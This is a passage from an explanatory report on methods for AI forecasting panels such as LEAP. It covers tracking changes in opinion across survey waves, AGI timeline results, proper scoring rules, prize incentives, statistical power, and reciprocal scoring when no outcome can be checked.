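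A few unusual experts can dominate the split because it uses squared distances. Suppose 99 experts each give a forecast with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5, and one more gives a forecast with the same standard deviation but a mean of 90. Disagreement then accounts for about two-thirds of the variance, even though 99 of the 100 experts agree exactly.

The split between uncertainty and disagreement also depends on the fitted tails. In the investment example, the lognormal curve's variance is 47% larger than the gamma curve's. If a panel's disagreement had the same variance as the gamma curve, uncertainty would make up 50% of the total variance with gamma curves and about 60% with lognormal ones. LEAP's 49% and 51% therefore support the conclusion that both matter a great deal, but not that one is larger.

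### Telling a change of mind from a change of sample

Suppose five panelists forecast 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, so the median is 30. Before the next survey, the lowest two leave. The other three repeat their forecasts, but the median rises to 40. A journalist comparing the two medians would wrongly report that experts had raised their forecasts by a third.

The remedy is to compare only the people who answered both times. In this case, their median was 40 before and 40 after.

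When panelists drop out, the published median can rise even though everyone who remains has lowered their forecast. If the three remaining panelists each lower their forecast by 5, from 30, 40 and 50 to 25, 35 and 45, the published median still rises from 30 to 35. The matched median, which includes only those three in both rounds, falls from 40 to 35.

Matching doesn't make the remaining panelists representative of those who left. Because LEAP loses members between waves, the organizers should compare the first-wave answers of those who stayed and those who left. If those answers were similar, it's more reasonable, though still unproven, to assume that both groups' forecasts would have changed in similar ways. The organizers should also recalculate the weights for the matched group, since weights designed for the full panel may not suit the people who remain.

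Even when the same people answer both rounds, the median can hide individual changes. If three people's forecasts move from 10, 30 and 50 to 30, 50 and 10, the median is 30 both times, but everyone has moved by at least 20 points. It's worth reporting how many people raised their forecasts, how many lowered them and by how much.

Organizers should be careful about explaining these movements by panelists' first forecasts. Each answer depends partly on chance, such as the panelist's mood or what she had just read. People who gave very low forecasts the first time will tend to give higher ones the second time, even if they've learned nothing, because whatever happened to lower their first answers is unlikely to recur exactly. A chart that appears to show skeptics changing their minds may show only this effect. Comparing groups that the organizers defined before the first survey, such as economists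 and superforecasters, largely avoids the problem.

### A fixed date or a fixed distance

A recurring question can ask about the same date each time or about a date that is always the same number of years away. LEAP's question about AI's impact by 2040 has a fixed date. In the eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also asked about AI's effect on the US over the next 20 years, and 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected a somewhat or very positive effect. If FRI asks this again in 2027, the period will end in 2047 instead of 2046.

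Whether a question uses a fixed date or a fixed number of years ahead affects what counts as a change of view. Consider a forecaster who thinks an event has a 5% chance of happening each year. With 15 years left until a fixed date, she gives it 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. If a year passes without the event, she should say 51%, because only 14 years are left. Her forecast falls even though she still thinks the annual chance is 5%. If she repeats 54%, she must now think the event is slightly more likely each year. If the question had been about "the next 15 years", 54% would have been the right answer both times.

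When a quantity is growing, forecasts for a fixed distance ahead can rise even if the forecaster's views haven't changed. If someone expects the share of work hours that are AI-assisted to rise by three percentage points a year indefinitely, her forecast for "five years from now" will rise by three points every year, while her forecast for 2030 will stay the same.

Fixed dates are therefore usually better for detecting updates. They also allow a check on whether a panel reacts to news quickly enough. The forecaster in the example sees a 5% chance that the event happens this year, which would raise her forecast to 100%, and a 95% chance that it doesn't, which would lower her forecast to 51.2%. The probability-weighted average of the two is 53.7%, which is her forecast today before rounding. A consistent forecaster never expects her forecast for a fixed date to rise or fall on average, because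 she would already have changed it. One rise could be a response to surprising news, but a panel whose forecasts for 2040 rise year after year on many questions has probably been updating too slowly.

Asking about a fixed number of years ahead is more useful than asking about a fixed year for finding out whether experts are becoming surer about the future. Their ranges for 2030 should narrow as 2030 approaches, simply because less can happen in the time left.

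### The repeated question on AI's impact by 2040

FRI first tested this with LEAP in the eighth wave, when it repeated the Technological Richter Scale question from the first wave. Panelists divide 100% among levels 5 to 10. Level 5 is a successful product in its own category, such as a leading brand of windshield wipers, and level 10 is an event that changes the fate of the planet, such as the rise of humans.

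FRI turned each person's answers into an expected level by multiplying each level by the probability they gave it and adding the results. For example, someone who gives 10% to level 6, 30% to level 7, 40% to level 8, 15% to level 9 and 5% to level 10 has an expected level of 7.75. The table compares the averages for people who answered both times.

| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
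|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and the public widened, from 0.68 of a level to 0.81.

The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't give margins of error for these changes, but they can be estimated roughly. Since 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, the changes would have a standard deviation of about 0.9 if they followed a bell curve. LEAP has only 60 superforecasters, so at least 204 of the 264 matched participants must be experts, which puts the standard error for experts at about 0.06. For superforecasters it is roughly 0.12. The experts' rise of 0.20 and the superforecasters' rise are each about three times their standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain either.

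About 40 people moved up by more than a level and 29 moved down by more than a level, so the large moves nearly canceled out. Unless the upward moves were much bigger than the downward ones, most of the average rise came from smaller changes, which suggests a general upward drift rather than a few large changes of mind.

The panelists' most likely levels changed more noticeably. The share of matched experts who gave their highest probability to level 8, a "technology of the century", rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice was level 7 in 2025 (38%) and level 8 in 2026 (43%). The average level is a better guide to the size of the change, because these figures can exaggerate it. For example, a panelist who moves from 36% on level 7 and 34% on level 8 to the reverse has barely changed her forecast but counts as having switched.

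The probabilities also rose only modestly. Experts gave an average chance of 63% to level 8 or higher and 32% to level 9 or higher in the first wave, and 70% and 35% in the eighth. These averages appear to include everyone who responded to each wave, so part of the rise could come from changes in who responded, but the matched results support the same conclusion.

The average level is a little hard to interpret because the scale is roughly logarithmic, like the earthquake scale it is modeled on. Each step up represents a much larger effect than the last. Moving ten percentage points of probability from level 5 to level 6 raises the average as much as moving them from level 9 to level 10, although the second change matters far more for planning. The average should therefore always appear with the probabilities for the top levels. In the eighth wave, experts gave level 10 an 11% chance and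 superforecasters gave it 8.5%.

### Timelines for human-level AI

In the same wave, FRI asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

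Panelists first gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They then forecast when this would happen, assuming that it does. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% probability. On the assumption that it happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, while the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance by 2047.

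The dates apply only if the panel agrees at some point this century that AGI exists, so they don't imply a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. Multiplying by the 80% chance of that agreement gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057 if it rose steadily between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying medians. FRI could get exact figures by doing the calculation for each panelist before taking medians.

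In this question, as in the scenario question from the first wave, panelists forecast what the panel will say. The panel might take several years to accept that a system meets the definition, so someone who expects AGI in 2040 and a long argument about it could reasonably answer 2045.

FRI's summaries of the ninth and tenth waves mention no repeated questions, so the impact question is the only published measure so far of how LEAP's panelists have changed their minds. In the sixth wave, FRI asked about US economic growth in each AI scenario, and in the tenth it asked a similar question about advanced economies as a group. Because the two questions cover different economies, even identical forecasts wouldn't show that panelists had kept the same views.

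## Scoring forecasts when the answer is known

When a question resolves, FRI scores each panelist's forecast by comparing it with the outcome. LEAP uses three kinds of forecast, and Murphy and colleagues give a scoring rule for each: the Brier score for probabilities, the S-score for quantiles, and squared error for single numbers. All three measure error, so lower scores are better.

### The three formulas

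The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (outcome − forecast)²

A panelist who gave 70% to an event that happened scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. If it hadn't happened, she would have scored 0.49. Someone who always says 50% always scores 0.25.

Some organizations add the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every score. GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, from Good Judgment's public forecasting site, gives 0.18 for the same 70% forecast. Published Brier scores can be compared directly only if they use the same scale.

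The S-score for quantiles is better known as the pinball loss. For a forecast q of the quantile τ (0.25, 0.5 or 0.75) and an outcome x:

Loss = τ × (x − q) if the outcome is above the forecast

Loss = (1 − τ) × (q − x) if the outcome is below it

Suppose two panelists forecast the top score on a benchmark, and the result is 90%.

| Quantile | First panelist | Loss | Second panelist | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
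| 25% | 40 | 0.25 × 50 = 12.5 | 60 | 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 |
| 50% | 60 | 0.5 × 30 = 15 | 80 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| 75% | 80 | 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 | 95 | 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 |
| Total | | 35 | | 13.75 |

The weights differ because a good 25th-percentile forecast should turn out too low three-quarters of the time. The penalty per point of error is therefore three times as large when the forecast is too high as when it is too low.

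A narrower range also lowers the pinball loss, but only if it is close to the outcome. If the outcome is 50, a forecast of 45, 50 and 55 has a loss of 2.5, and a forecast of 20, 50 and 80 has a loss of 15. If the outcome is 80, the narrow forecast has a loss of 42.5 and the wide one 30.

The score for a single-number forecast is the squared error, so lower is better. A panelist who predicts that 70% of experts will call hallucination a serious limitation, when 55% do, scores 15², or 225. An error of 30 points would score 900, four times as much.

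### Why honest forecasts score best

All three rules are proper. For the Brier score, the proof takes a few lines. Suppose a panelist believes an event has probability p and reports q. Her expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= p − 2pq + q²

= p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The score a forecaster expects to get is the sum of two terms. The first is the variance of the outcome given her beliefs, which her report doesn't affect. The second is the squared difference between the probability she reports and the one she believes, which is zero only if she reports exactly what she believes. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, uses the same result to describe skill. If p is the event's true probability, her expected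 score is some unavoidable randomness plus the square of her error, which is the difference between her forecast and p.

The pinball loss works similarly. If a panelist raises her 25% point slightly, her loss falls by 0.25 per unit if the outcome is above it and rises by 0.75 per unit if the outcome is below it. The expected decrease and increase are equal when she thinks there is a 25% chance that the outcome will be below the point, which is the definition of a 25% point.

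Other sensible-looking rules reward panelists for misreporting their beliefs. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, a panelist who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42, for reporting 70%, but only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had a version of this problem with ForecastBench, its test of forecasting accuracy. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* explains that in March 2026 FRI introduced the Brier Index, which converts Brier scores to a scale where 50% matches coin-flip guessing and 100% is perfect foresight. A reader pointed out that on a single question the index amounts to the plain difference between the forecast and the outcome. FRI acknowledged the technical error and published an addendum on why it doesn't affect the ForecastBench ranking.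 Organizers can use an index like this to display results, but they shouldn't use it to set pay.

### A weakness with rare disasters

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, points out that the Brier score penalizes an error of a given size equally, whatever the true probability. That makes it a weak test for rare events. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance and a forecaster gives it 0.01%, understating the risk a hundredfold. Her error adds about 0.0001 to her expected penalty, the same as saying 51% when the true chance is 50%.

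The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Its expected penalty for the first mistake is about 180 times its expected penalty for the second. But anyone who gives 0% to an event that happens gets an infinitely bad score. Metaculus avoids this by limiting forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%, according to its *Scores FAQ*. For LEAP's questions about catastrophes, the log score would give panelists more reason to think hard about whether a risk is 1% or 0.01%, though few of those questions are likely to resolve while the panel is running.

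### What a Brier score is made of

An average Brier score combines several things, and MacKay gives the standard way of separating them:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Suppose a panelist says 20% on 50 questions, of which 10 resolve "yes", and 70% on another 50, of which 40 resolve "yes". Half of the 100 events happened, so the uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, which is what she would have scored by saying 50% every time. Resolution measures how well she separated likely events from unlikely ones. The two groups' rates of 20% and 80% are each 0.3 from the overall rate, so resolution is 0.3², or 0.09. Reliability measures her calibration. She was exactly right on the first group and 0.1 too low on the second, so reliability is the average of 0 and 0.1², or 0.005. Her score is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.005 = 0.165.

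This is more useful feedback than the score alone. Fixing her calibration would improve her score by at most 0.005, so to do much better she would have to improve at distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't.

### Making scores comparable

Organizers can't just average raw scores, because some questions are harder than others. A forecaster who always gives the long-run average scores 0.25 in a place where it rains on half of all days, but 0.09 where it rains on one day in ten. Quantities also come in different units, so a pinball loss of 35 might be 35 percentage points on one question and 35 billion dollars on another.

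The usual remedy is to standardize the scores:

Standardized score = (panelist's score − panel's average score) / standard deviation of the panel's scores

Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, define a standardized score that researchers have used in studies of superforecasters. A score of −1 means that the panelist did one standard deviation better than average, whatever the units.

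Extreme losses can distort the calculation. Suppose five panelists have losses of 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18. The best panelist scores −1.41 and the fourth scores +0.71. If the fifth panelist makes a typing error and her loss is 1,000 instead of 18, the first four all score between −0.51 and −0.49, so the question hardly distinguishes them. Capping her loss at 20 when computing the average and standard deviation restores most of the difference, with the best scoring −1.28 and the fourth +0.46.

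Murphy and colleagues say FRI often trims or caps data this way. The organizer also has to decide whether the cap applies to the outlier's own score. If it doesn't, the fifth panelist's standardized score is about 286, and she could never make up for it.

A less obvious problem with dividing by the standard deviation is that it can make a proper scoring rule improper. Suppose half the members of a large panel give an event a 5% chance and half give it 15%. The standard deviation of their Brier scores will be 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.09 if it does, so errors count nine times as much in the first case. A panelist who believes the chance is 10% would get her best expected standardized score by reporting about 1.2%.

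In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) explain that subtracting other people's scores preserves the incentive for honesty, but dividing by something that depends on the outcome can destroy it. For probabilities, it's enough to subtract the other panelists' average score, since Brier scores are on the same scale. For quantities, the organizer can divide by a number chosen before anyone knows the outcome, such as the typical yearly change in the series. The leaderboard of the Social Science Prediction Platform divides numerical errors by a baseline standard deviation.

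A more elaborate method comes from standardized testing. Item response models estimate each person's skill, each question's difficulty, and how well each question separates strong forecasters from weak ones. Atanasov and Himmelstein note that these models can also adjust for when people made their forecasts. This adjustment matters less for LEAP, where everyone answers within a few weeks.

### How Metaculus and GJ Open compare forecasters

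Both sites let people join a question at any time and revise their answers, so they average scores over the life of the question. Both then compare each person with the crowd, but in different ways.

The Metaculus Peer score, where higher is better, subtracts the average of everyone else's log scores from the forecaster's own and multiplies the difference by 100. GJ Open's Relative Brier Score, where lower is better, subtracts the crowd's median Brier score from the forecaster's and multiplies the difference by the share of days she had a forecast in place. The table shows both scores for three people who answer on the first day and never revise.

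| Forecast | Metaculus, event happens | GJ Open, event happens | Metaculus, event doesn't happen | GJ Open, event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +37.9 | −0.24 | −80.5 | +0.56 |
| 60% | −5.3 | 0 | +23.5 | 0 |
| 50% | −32.6 | +0.18 | +57.0 | −0.22 |

The Peer scores in each column add up to zero, because every point one person gains comes from the others. On GJ Open, the forecaster with the median score gets zero, and extreme forecasts have less effect on everyone else's results. If the first forecaster had been active for only half the time the question was open, and the median had stayed the same, her score would have been −0.12 instead of −0.24.

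A forecaster who skips a question gets zero on both sites, which lets people pick their questions. Young notes in *Scoring Rules* that a score relative to the community encourages people to answer only when they think they know more than the community does. A plain average is worse, because someone with an average Brier score of 0.15 would hurt it by answering a question that is truly a coin flip, even if she correctly forecast 50%.

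### Late joiners, skipped questions and repeated dates

Skipping is less of a problem on a panel, since FRI pays people to complete whole surveys, but panelists still join late and waive questions. Ranking them by average score favors people who have answered very few questions, because a few lucky answers can put them at the top, while ranking by total score favors people who have been there longest. Suppose one panelist beats the panel's average by 0.01 on each of 60 questions, and a newcomer beats it by 0.03 on each of six. The newcomer has the better average, and the veteran has the better total (0.60 against 0.18), but the two records are about equally strong evidence of skill. The veteran's lead per question is a third as large, but luck also affects an average over 60 questions only about a third as much as an average over six.

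One solution is to require a minimum number of forecasts. The Social Science Prediction Platform ranks people on numerical accuracy only after they have made at least ten forecasts across five studies. LEAP instead scales late joiners' exposure to prizes by the share of questions they answer. Murphy and colleagues also promise that answering a question will never reduce anyone's chance of a prize. Scoring skipped questions as zero would break that promise, because a panelist who expected to do worse than average would be better off skipping.

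When a question asks about several dates, each date needs a lower weight. If the organizer counts all nine numbers in LEAP's FrontierMath question separately, a panelist who is wrong about AI's mathematical ability is penalized nine times. Metaculus reduces the weight of tournament questions that are highly correlated with others, especially questions in a group. A panel could give each date a third of a question's weight, as long as it fixes the weights in advance.

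Another problem is that questions like "Will this happen by 2030?" can resolve "yes" early but "no" only at the deadline, so early results favor whoever expects the most to happen. Suppose 20 events each have a 50% chance, and five have happened by 2028. If the organizer scores only those five, a panelist who said 90% every time has an average Brier score of 0.01 (lower is better), while one who correctly said 50% averages 0.25. If ten of the events have happened by the deadline, the averages across all 20 are 0.41 and 0.25. Metaculus deals with early resolution by counting the remaining days as zeros. For a panel that collects one forecast per question, it's simpler to wait for the deadline before scoring any question in the group.

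### How prizes can reward dishonesty

A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only if panelists care about their expected score. If the organizer pays only the top scorer, panelists care about finishing first instead.

Witkowski and colleagues give an example in which two forecasters compete for a prize. The first believes an event is 80% likely, and the second believes it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it does happen, which raises her estimated chance of winning to 80% even though her expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to about 0.18.

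People do behave this way. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 contest to forecast college basketball games, who modeled what his competitors would submit and chose the entry most likely to finish in the top five. A contestant in the lead has the opposite incentive, to be cautious. MacKay was ahead in his department's 2010 World Cup contest with a few games left, so he protected his lead by submitting more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. They turned out to be almost the same as the bookmakers' odds, which his closest rival had been submitting throughout.

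Bonuses with a threshold have similar effects. The panel at the Social Science Prediction Platform offers an extra $300 to forecasters who complete 12 months and finish in the top half for accuracy. Near the end of the year, someone just below the cutoff has a reason to gamble, while someone just above it has a reason to stay close to the other panelists' forecasts. Keeping the rankings private until the year ends would make both strategies harder.

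Metaculus uses a gentler curve, making tournament prizes proportional to the square of a forecaster's total Peer score. This still rewards risk, because a certain total of 10 earns 100 shares of the prize pool, while an even chance of 0 or 20 earns 200 shares on average. Metaculus says that with enough independent questions the method is effectively proper for the top quarter of forecasters, and that those with scores near zero might gain a tiny amount by exaggerating.

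The safest method is to pay everyone in direct proportion to their score, but the incentive is weak. If an organizer pays $100 × (1 − Brier score) for each question, a panelist whose forecast is ten percentage points away from what she believes expects to earn only $1 less than if she had reported her belief. That may be why organizers like large prizes, which attract attention even though they distort the forecasts.

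### Turning the prize into a lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that always picks its winner by a fixed rule can give everyone a strict incentive to be honest. Their remedy is to draw the winner at random, with better odds for better forecasters. For a single question with n forecasters, forecaster i wins with probability:

1/n + (1/n) × (Rᵢ − average R of the others)

R is 1 minus the Brier score. Every forecaster starts with an equal chance of winning, which then rises or falls depending on how her R compares with the others'. The chances always add up to 1. Each forecaster's chance rises linearly with her own R, so she again does best by reporting the probability she believes.

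Here is how it changes the previous example, from the point of view of the forecaster who believes 80%.

| Her report | Chance of winning if the event happens | Chance if it doesn't | Overall chance, by her own belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 48.5% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
| 95% (exaggerated) | 50.4% | 45.4% | 49.4% |

With many questions, the organizer averages each person's chances across them and holds one draw. This remains honest even if the outcomes are related.

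In a large panel, however, the lottery hardly favors skill. With n experts, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, which is about 0.6% for a panel of 339. If one expert's average Brier score is 0.15 and the others average 0.20, her chance rises only from 0.295% to 0.310%. For a $10,000 prize, her better forecasts add about $1.50 to her expected winnings.

A second version holds a separate lottery for every question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But with 60 questions and 339 experts, at least 279 people would win no lotteries, and luck would largely decide who won among the rest. This version also relies on panelists believing that the questions' outcomes are independent, which is a poor assumption for a panel about AI.

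For a panel of LEAP's size, a modest bonus proportional to each person's score seems better than either lottery. If the organizers must have a big prize, they should use the first lottery and accept that the winner won't necessarily be the best forecaster. Because a place on a published list of top forecasters is also a prize, they should be careful about publishing one.

### What LEAP has disclosed about its prizes

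Murphy and colleagues name the three scoring rules and outline how FRI adjusts for difficulty and scale, but they leave the complete method to later updates. They also warn in a footnote that large prizes for top performers can encourage extreme forecasts. Their account of scoring omits the size of the accuracy prizes, the number of winners, and the formula that turns a score into money. Without that formula, nobody outside FRI can tell whether LEAP's prizes preserve its scoring rules' incentive for honesty.

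FRI keeps its criteria for judging rationales secret to prevent gaming. That reason doesn't apply to accuracy prizes if the scoring formula is proper, because panelists who study the formula will find that they get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

FRI can judge rationales for a prize as soon as a wave closes, but it has to wait for outcomes to award accuracy prizes. On a question about 2040, the rationale prize may be the only one a panelist can realistically hope to win. That prize rewards careful explanation, but a persuasive rationale can accompany a bad forecast.

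### How many questions it takes to find skill

Even with a perfect scoring rule, a short record is weak evidence of who forecasts better. MacKay compares an imaginary forecaster who knows the true probabilities with one who is always ten percentage points off. When the true probability is 50%, the second forecaster's expected Brier score is worse by only 0.01 per question. The difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the standard deviation of the average difference shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. The worse forecaster therefore gets the better average score 16% of the time over 100 questions and 2% of the time over 400.

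By the same reasoning, if the worse forecaster's error is e, it takes roughly (2/e)² questions before the expected difference between the forecasters' scores is twice the standard deviation due to chance.

| Error of the worse forecaster | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 100 |
| 10 percentage points | 400 |
| 5 percentage points | 1,600 |

According to FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one. That number corresponds to an error of about six points under this rule.

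Real panels have far fewer questions to score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, about three years after the tournament. With that many questions, MacKay's worse forecaster would beat the perfect one about 27% of the time. LEAP asks at most 72 questions a year, and many of them won't resolve for years.

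In practice, nobody knows the true probabilities, so organizers have to compare forecasters with each other. MacKay's rule of thumb is that if two people's forecasts typically differ by ten percentage points, their average Brier scores over 100 questions should differ by more than 0.02 before anyone concludes that one forecaster is better. He won his own World Cup contest by 0.002 and thinks he was probably lucky.

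Metaculus Journal's *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* reports similar results from simulations that tested a perfect forecaster against noisier ones. With 100 questions, even a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time. With 50 questions, a forecaster who was off by an average of 6.5 points beat the perfect one about 24% of the time.

The ten best bots' narrow loss to professional forecasters in summer 2026 could also easily have been due to chance. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for the gap of 0.26 points per question, which means that two equally good sides would show a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The result is no evidence that either side was better, though it doesn't prove that they were equal.

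### Why the winner may not be the best

Identifying the best forecaster in a large group is harder than comparing two people. In Aldous's simulations of 100-question contests, a forecaster with a typical error of 10 points beat one with an error of 15 points 78% of the time. But when he simulated 300 contestants, with errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 points, the very best never won, and the most likely winner ranked around 100th in accuracy.

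A weaker forecaster can win a large contest because the best contestants all give nearly the same forecasts and get nearly the same score. The weaker ones scatter around the true probabilities, and when there are many of them, a few will err in the lucky direction on most questions. Suppose every true probability is 50% and forecasts are judged by Brier score, where lower is better. A perfect forecaster always totals 25 over 100 questions. Someone who says 30% or 70% at random expects 29, but with a standard deviation of 2, so among hundreds of such people a lucky one may score 23.

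When no contestant was close to perfect, with errors from 15 to 45 points, the result was less dramatic. Better forecasters were more likely to win, although winners still came from further down the ranking than most people would guess. Aldous also assumes that contestants make independent errors, whereas real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong together. He quotes research showing that superforecasters stayed accurate over two further years and hundreds of questions, which luck alone can't easily explain.

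Their record suggests a good test for LEAP. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could choose the panelists who were most accurate on one set of questions and see whether they also do better than the others on the next set. In its report on the fourth wave, FRI said it looked forward to identifying the most accurate forecasters and seeing what they believe about other topics. Those beliefs will be informative only if these forecasters are also more accurate on new questions.

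Organizers who check the rankings every month also risk finding a "significant" lead by chance, and the risk grows with each check. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* offers a method that remains valid however often they check. It works for any score with fixed limits, including the Brier score.

### Why AI questions supply less evidence than their number suggests

The calculations so far assume that questions are independent, but questions about AI often aren't, because one advance in training can raise scores on mathematics, programming and science benchmarks together. FRI found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on all three XPT benchmarks it examined. Those underestimates may reflect one mistake about the pace of AI more than three separate ones.

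Suppose an optimist gives 80% to each of ten benchmark milestones and a pessimist gives 20%, and all ten happen. The results favor the optimist by 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, if the milestones are independent, but by only four to one if a single breakthrough determines whether all ten happen or none do. Witkowski and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where questions are exact copies of one another, the questions after the first add nothing, and no contest design can change that.

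Most cases lie between these extremes. If every pair of n questions has a correlation of r, they carry about as much information about a forecaster who leans the same way on all of them as this many independent questions:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.1 between questions, 100 questions give about as much information as nine independent ones, and 1,000 give about as much as ten, so adding more questions of the same kind would barely help. An optimist whose forecasts are all ten points too high would beat a perfect forecaster 38% of the time over the 100 correlated questions, compared with 16% if the questions were independent.

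Adding panelists doesn't solve the problem either. If 339 experts and 60 superforecasters answer the same 38 questions, the organizer has thousands of forecasts but only 38 outcomes, and one surprising year for AI could decide which group looks more accurate.

It helps more to ask about outcomes that can move in different directions, such as electricity use, school policy and court rulings, which depend partly on AI progress but also on much else. The organizer can then recalculate the ranking, leaving out one subject at a time. If a group's lead disappears without the benchmark questions, she has learned that the group was right about benchmarks, but she has little reason yet to trust its wage forecasts.

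## Scoring when there is no answer to check

Proper scoring rules need an outcome, and some forecasts won't have one for a long time. If a panelist forecasts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100, FRI can't use the result to reward her this decade. Other forecasts may never have an outcome, because no data source measures what they are about. Nobody will ever observe how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 in 2020 under a policy that the government didn't adopt.

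Disasters also weaken the incentive to forecast honestly. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of someone who forecasts whether a firm will go bankrupt and is later paid for accuracy. She is paid only if the firm survives, so she does best by putting the risk at zero. A panelist forecasting the risk of human extinction has the same incentive.

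### LEAP's order of preference

Murphy and colleagues list three ways to settle a LEAP question. FRI prefers to use a reputable data source or research it commissions with expert help. If neither is available, it asks panelists for their best estimate of the true value when the target date arrives, and treats the panel's answer as the outcome. As a last resort, it uses intersubjective scoring, which compares each panelist's answers with other people's.

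It makes sense to prefer scoring against real outcomes, because a panelist's best answer then doesn't depend on what anyone else says. An organizer can keep this advantage even if she can afford to research only a few questions. If she has ten questions that are each expensive to settle, she can promise to pick one at random, commission a study of it, and pay for accuracy on that question alone. Panelists don't know which one she will pick, so they do best by answering all ten honestly. To keep the incentive on each question as strong, the prize must be ten times what she would pay per question if she settled them all.

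Panel estimates are a reasonable second choice, since people in 2030 will know far more about 2030 than forecasters did in 2025. But a wrong estimate can reverse the forecasters' ranking. Suppose one panelist forecast that AI tools would take up 10% of school lesson time and another forecast 20%. The true figure is 12%, but the panel estimates 18%. Under squared error, the first panelist's penalty is 64 instead of 4, and the second's is 4 instead of 64.

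The panel may also repeat its old mistakes, because someone who expected AI to spread quickly may later be inclined to overestimate how far it has spread. Asking people who joined after the original forecasts would reduce this problem. Panelists also need a reason to estimate carefully. FRI expects to use an intersubjective method to give them one, so its second option partly depends on its third.

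### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose splitting forecasters into two groups and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median.

Suppose the five members of one group put the risk of some catastrophe at 2%, 4%, 5%, 9% and 20%. Their median is 5%. A member of the other group who said 6% has a squared error of 1, and one who said 12% has a squared error of 49. The organizer scores the first group against the second group's median in the same way, and can pay everyone as soon as the survey closes.

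If a forecaster expects the other group to work hard and get close to the truth, her best guess of their median is also her best guess of the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as the point everyone can expect everyone else to converge on.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can settle on more than one answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, with a prize only if all three agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. In each case, nobody could gain by changing her answer alone. The proposed remedy is to include one forecaster who always does the serious work, so that the others can win only by matching her.

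That remedy is too weak for the version that uses medians. If eleven of a group's twelve members say zero and the conscientious one says 500 million, the median is still zero, and the other group does best by saying zero as well. A forecaster has reason to be honest only if she believes that most of the other group will make an effort, that careful people will reach similar answers, and that the group doesn't lean in a direction she can predict. This is why the method relies on people with strong forecasting records.

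### A test with known outcomes

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions that would resolve within a month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in New York. They recruited 1,479 people online and kept 1,284 after excluding those who rushed, failed checks or gave illogical answers. They randomly assigned participants to three groups, which could win $100 prizes in different ways. The first group could win by forecasting accurately, the second by coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and the third by chance.

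Everyone gave five percentiles for each question. The table shows the typical participant's standardized error, where lower is better.

| Group | People | Error of the 50% forecast | Error across all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prize | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prize for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prize for matching outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

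Each accuracy prize improved the forecasts. On the first measure, the difference between the two prizes could easily be due to chance. On the second, the people who forecast outcomes did slightly better. But that measure adds up the squared errors of all five percentiles, which favors narrow ranges even when a forecaster has good reason to be unsure. The outcome group's typical range was narrower on eight of the ten questions, so its better score may not mean it judged uncertainty better.

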